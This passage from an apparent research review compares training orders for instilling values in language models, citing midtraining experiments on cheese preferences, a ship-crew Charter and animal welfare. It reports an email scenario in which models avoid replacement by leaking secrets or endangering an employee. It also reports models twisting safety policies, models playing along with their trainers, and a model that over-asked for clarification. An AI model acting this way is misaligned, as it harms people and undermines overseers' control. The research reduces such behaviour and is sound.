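The two main studies also don't separate the effect of starting early from that of continuing throughout pretraining. Minder and colleagues trained their token-zero model on reflections until the end of pretraining, and Sam and colleagues never stopped the interventions they started at 0%. An advantage for these models could come from the first reflections, the long exposure, or the variety of documents around the reflections. To isolate the effect of the first reflections, researchers would have to stop them after, say, the first 50 billion tokens, continue with ordinary text, and compare the result with a model trained on the same reflections in a later block of the same length.

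None of the studies of values used an early-only design. In the closest condition, Feng and colleagues put all the music text into pretraining and none into post-training. The model then learned chemistry without seeing any music text, and it retained the music fairly well. But the music text had been spread over the whole of pretraining, so this wasn't an early-only design either.

Experiments that train models on one kind of text after another are closer in form, though they don't involve values. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that some models forgot the kind of text they had learned first when the later training data contained none of it. A training method that encourages a network to reconcile the different kinds of text reduced this forgetting. The small models that lost their German or Finnish while learning English are a similar case. Values learned only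 at the start of training might disappear in the same way, but early blur has lasting effects on image networks, so such a loss isn't inevitable.

### Prediction in place of reward

The argument from shard theory is about reward, but the value-laden text in these studies taught the models through prediction. The two are more alike than they may seem. When a language model trains on a piece of text, each weight *w* changes by

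Δw = η × ∂ log p(next token | text so far) / ∂w

This is the REINFORCE rule with the reward term fixed at 1 and the action taken from the text. An inactive feature still can't strengthen its link to the output, and a token the model already predicts well produces little change. The points about missing concepts and blocking therefore carry over reasonably well.

These experiments leave out the route by which early behaviour most clearly affected later learning in the juice example, which was by changing later experience. A model that predicts kind reflections well reads exactly the same next document as one that predicts them badly. Training also rewards the model for matching the character's words, whether or not those words lead to anything the character is supposed to value.

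OpenAI's experiment included reinforcement learning, but only after the concepts were in place, and it rewarded mathematics, coding and reasoning. Minder and colleagues consider it an open problem whether the character they trained would survive reinforcement learning.

Rewarding a language model before it has concepts may be difficult. Moskvoretskii and colleagues couldn't extract persona vectors from the earliest checkpoints, partly because the models didn't yet write coherently enough. By the time a model can write sentences that a trainer could sensibly reward as kind or honest, it may already have at least a crude concept of cruelty. A small agent in a simulated world would be a better subject for this experiment, because it can act long before it represents much.

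## Teaching the concepts first and the behaviour second

An obvious alternative to pre-conceptual shaping is to let the system learn the intended concept first and train the behaviour afterwards. Turner's diamond proposal was an early plan of this kind, and several teams tried versions of it on language models in 2026.

The main reason to teach the concepts first is to avoid blocking, where a cue that already predicts reward keeps a later cue from being learned. If a robot already has the concept of a diamond, the concept gets a share of the credit from the first reward, before a cruder cue such as a shiny patch can block it. A few contrast cases with glass could then teach the robot to rely on the concept instead of the shine.

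Even when a model already has the relevant concept, training may not tie the behaviour to it. In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind described trying to teach Gemini 3 Flash "appropriate agency" with examples in which it asked for clarification of vague questions. The model started asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Gemini almost certainly had the concept of a vague question, but the examples rarely included a clear one, so they did little to distinguish "ask when the question is vague" from "always ask".

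### Understanding the training as well

Waiting is also risky, because a system that understands honesty may also understand that it is in training. As in the diamond example, its behaviour could then come to depend on "what the trainer will reward", and it would be honest only while it expected honesty to be rewarded.

Early reward can therefore attach a behaviour to something too crude, and late reward to something too sophisticated. The best time to reward honesty would be in between, when the system has a concept of honesty but not of its own training. Turner's robot gets its first rewards in such a period. A language model may never go through one, because ordinary pretraining text includes plenty of discussion of how companies train AI systems.

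### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the concepts-first order in *Model Spec Midtraining*, in work with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A model spec is a developer's document setting out how its model should behave. The researchers trained models first on synthetic documents about a spec and the reasons behind it, then on demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec intends.

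The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same demonstrations of an assistant preferring, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

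A more realistic test put models in charge of a company's email. The model discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The demonstrations contained nothing like this, only short conversations. Li and colleagues compared documents followed by demonstrations with a standard alternative, demonstrations that also spell out the assistant's reasoning:

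| Model | Harmful actions before this training | After demonstrations with reasoning | After documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to this result. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same performance. Given enough demonstrations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, so in that case the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

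Li and colleagues also varied what the documents explained. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, one added the reasons for each rule, and one added sub-rules of the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the reasons did more to stop the models from twisting their own safety policies to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons.

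One commenter on this work thought it mattered a lot whether a model reads such documents before it has any concept of itself. Before then, the easiest lesson is "I am the AI that these documents describe". Afterwards, the model could conclude that its developers want to see certain traits and that it had better play along. The cheese models read the documents before instruction tuning, and the email models read them after it. A capable model might also work out later that the documents were synthetic, regardless of when it read them.

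### Did the documents change what the demonstrations taught?

A model that does best after both kinds of training hasn't necessarily connected them, because each could simply have added its own effect. If *T* is how often a model expresses the value in question, the connection should appear in

T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model prefers the cheaper option 40% of the time with neither the documents nor the cheese demonstrations, 45% with the demonstrations alone, 60% with the documents alone and 65% with both. The demonstrations add 5 percentage points with or without the documents, so the sum 0.65 − 0.45 − 0.60 + 0.40 is 0. The score is highest with both, but the documents haven't changed what the model learned from the demonstrations.

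*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models and calculated this quantity. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama scored 0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo scored 0.01 and 0.20. The documents can evidently change which concept inherits a behaviour, but not reliably in models of this kind.

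The main experiment by Baines and colleagues used an invented world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. It can pick the cheapest crew or follow a seven-clause Charter that never mentions price. The researchers first trained each copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the Charter, dispatchers who maximise profit, or unrelated subjects. They then trained the copies on 8,192 demonstrations. In the basic version, the Charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew, so the demonstrations fit either motive. In other versions, the researchers replaced 164 demonstrations (2%) with cases where the motives conflicted. The table shows how often each copy later chose the Charter's crew when it was not the cheapest.

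| Documents read first | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined which motive controlled behaviour. This is good evidence for one part of the third premise, that a learner's history can determine which concept prevails when several fit the same behaviour. However, the history here consisted of explanations, not earlier behaviour.

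A few conflicting demonstrations then outweighed most of that history, much as random coins in 2% of levels changed what the CoinRun agents pursued. In the last column, models that had read about profit still followed the Charter half as often as those that had read unrelated text, so Baines and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the effect of the documents as erased. They also found that the documents gave some protection in a repeat of the email test. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time if it had read the documents and 65% if it hadn't. At 20%, even the model that had read the documents misbehaved at its original rate.

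The Charter models that switched to the cheapest crew could still answer questions about the Charter, and their stated preference was for following rules over making a profit. They still had the concept, but it had largely stopped determining their choice. Google DeepMind's team saw a similar gap in its early models, which could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

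Reinforcement learning, which is closer to the mechanism in shard theory, weakened the connection further. Baines and colleagues rewarded a Gemma model for correct assignments in the ambiguous cases. Without written reasoning, the model trained on text about the Charter differed from the control by only about 8 percentage points, and both came to prefer the cheapest crew. When allowed to reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

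About half of the documents went beyond explanation and worked through a case in which a dispatcher applied a rule. In a smaller Gemma model, documents with worked cases raised Charter-following from 22% to 65%, but descriptions alone raised it only to 37%. So part of the benefit of "concepts first" may come from reading about the behaviour itself. Most conditions also had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

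### Documents about compassion

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared documents and demonstrations as alternatives. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,700 synthetic reports and policy papers that treat animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions, and a second copy on questions about animals with compassionate answers. Another language model graded their answers to 26 new questions, and the first copy scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%.

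The advantage faded when both copies trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. For animals, the effect of the documents therefore survived only the shorter training, although Brazilek and Tidmarsh list its survival through conventional fine-tuning among their contributions. A gain in compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, did persist through a round of later training. They measured this gain against a model trained on documents about urban density.

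The first copy also trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second on only 0.19 million, so the comparison can't show that explanations work better than demonstrations. The later scores don't measure forgetting alone, either. Both copies improved between 2,500 and 5,000 unrelated examples, which suggests that the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that order explains why the effects of Tice and colleagues' documents lasted better. Tice and colleagues trained their model on the documents before assistant training, whereas Llama was already an assistant when it was trained on the documents about animals. Google DeepMind's team also had more success starting from a pretrained model than from a post-trained one, but it changed several other things at the same time. If order is the reason, the relevant order is that of the documents and the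 assistant training, since Llama must have had a concept of animal suffering long before either.

### Ordered moral education

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting much earlier. Developers would use existing models to rewrite the whole pretraining corpus so that it expresses a set of values from the first token. The new model would read all its text as the experience of a single "I". *Moby Dick*, for instance, might begin with a remark that "I" am reading it today, and other texts would become conversations with a teacher or a grandfather. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder and colleagues) later tested a related idea, using first-person reflections but not an ordered corpus.

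Aydin and colleagues would also arrange the corpus from simple to complex. Early text would contain simple definitions of honesty, later text would describe historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and the last would present dilemmas from journalism, medicine and law. They expect this order to make values harder to separate from the model's knowledge and skills, and therefore harder to remove, but the proposal includes no experiments.

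Another proposal, from an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides a model's moral education into four stages. The model first learns simple categories such as harm, care, trust and deception. It then sees the same patterns in many different settings, so that it stops depending on particular names and plots. In the third stage, it studies cases where norms conflict, such as an honest remark that would hurt someone. Finally, stories about powerful but restrained characters give it a coherent idea of the kind of agent it should be.

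The essay argues that early moral categories would change what the model learns from everything it reads afterwards. For example, a model that could already recognise betrayal would learn something about trust from a novel about it, where another model would learn only the plot. This is plausible, since labels for animate and inanimate actors greatly helped Treger and Ullman's network to learn what came next. It is also testable, although the essay doesn't test it. The essay cites the timing experiments of Sam and colleagues in support, but their results fit a moderate delay at least as well as an early start, and the experiments didn't vary the order of moral ideas.

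Both proposals begin early, but neither rewards a behaviour before the matching concept exists. A definition of honesty is a way of teaching the concept. Aydin and colleagues specify that basic language ability must come before dialogue training. Their plan shapes behaviour before the concept exists only if the "I" in the earliest text acts honestly before the model can represent honesty, and that period could be short. If either plan worked, it would show that concepts should be taught early, but the behaviour could still be trained last.

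### Running both sequences

To compare the two orders directly, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same demonstrations and explanatory documents, giving one copy the demonstrations first and the other the documents first. They would then test both copies on cases where following the surface cue leads to a different action than applying the concept.

The invented trading world suits this well, because no model could have learned the Charter in pretraining. One copy would read about the Charter and then learn to assign crews from the ambiguous demonstrations. The other would learn to assign crews first, when it could connect the choices to price but not to the Charter, and read about the Charter afterwards. If the second copy still chose the cheapest crew more often than the first, its early habit would have blocked the better concept. If the copies behaved alike, the order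 would have made no difference, as the sceptics expect. If the second copy followed the Charter more often, shaping behaviour early would have worked better than waiting for the concept.

Simply reversing the order would cause two problems. Whatever a model learns last tends to have an advantage, so both copies should finish with the same block of ordinary training. The juice story also requires some reward after the concept has formed, so a fairer version would give the second copy half of its demonstrations before the documents and half after, while the first copy would get all of its demonstrations after the documents.

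Another pair of copies could test whether early behaviour selects the concept. The right crew would always be the cheapest in one copy's early demonstrations and the most experienced in the other's. Both copies would then train on the same documents and the same later demonstrations, in which price, experience and the Charter all pointed to the same crew. Any lasting difference in their choices would have to come from the early behaviour.

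None of the teams above ran the documents and demonstrations in both orders. Baines and colleagues came closest, in a smaller experiment on when to train a model on the documents. Some copies were trained on them before instruction tuning, and others after 90% of it. But the demonstrations of how to assign crews came last in every case, so no copy learned the behaviour before it was trained on the documents about the Charter.
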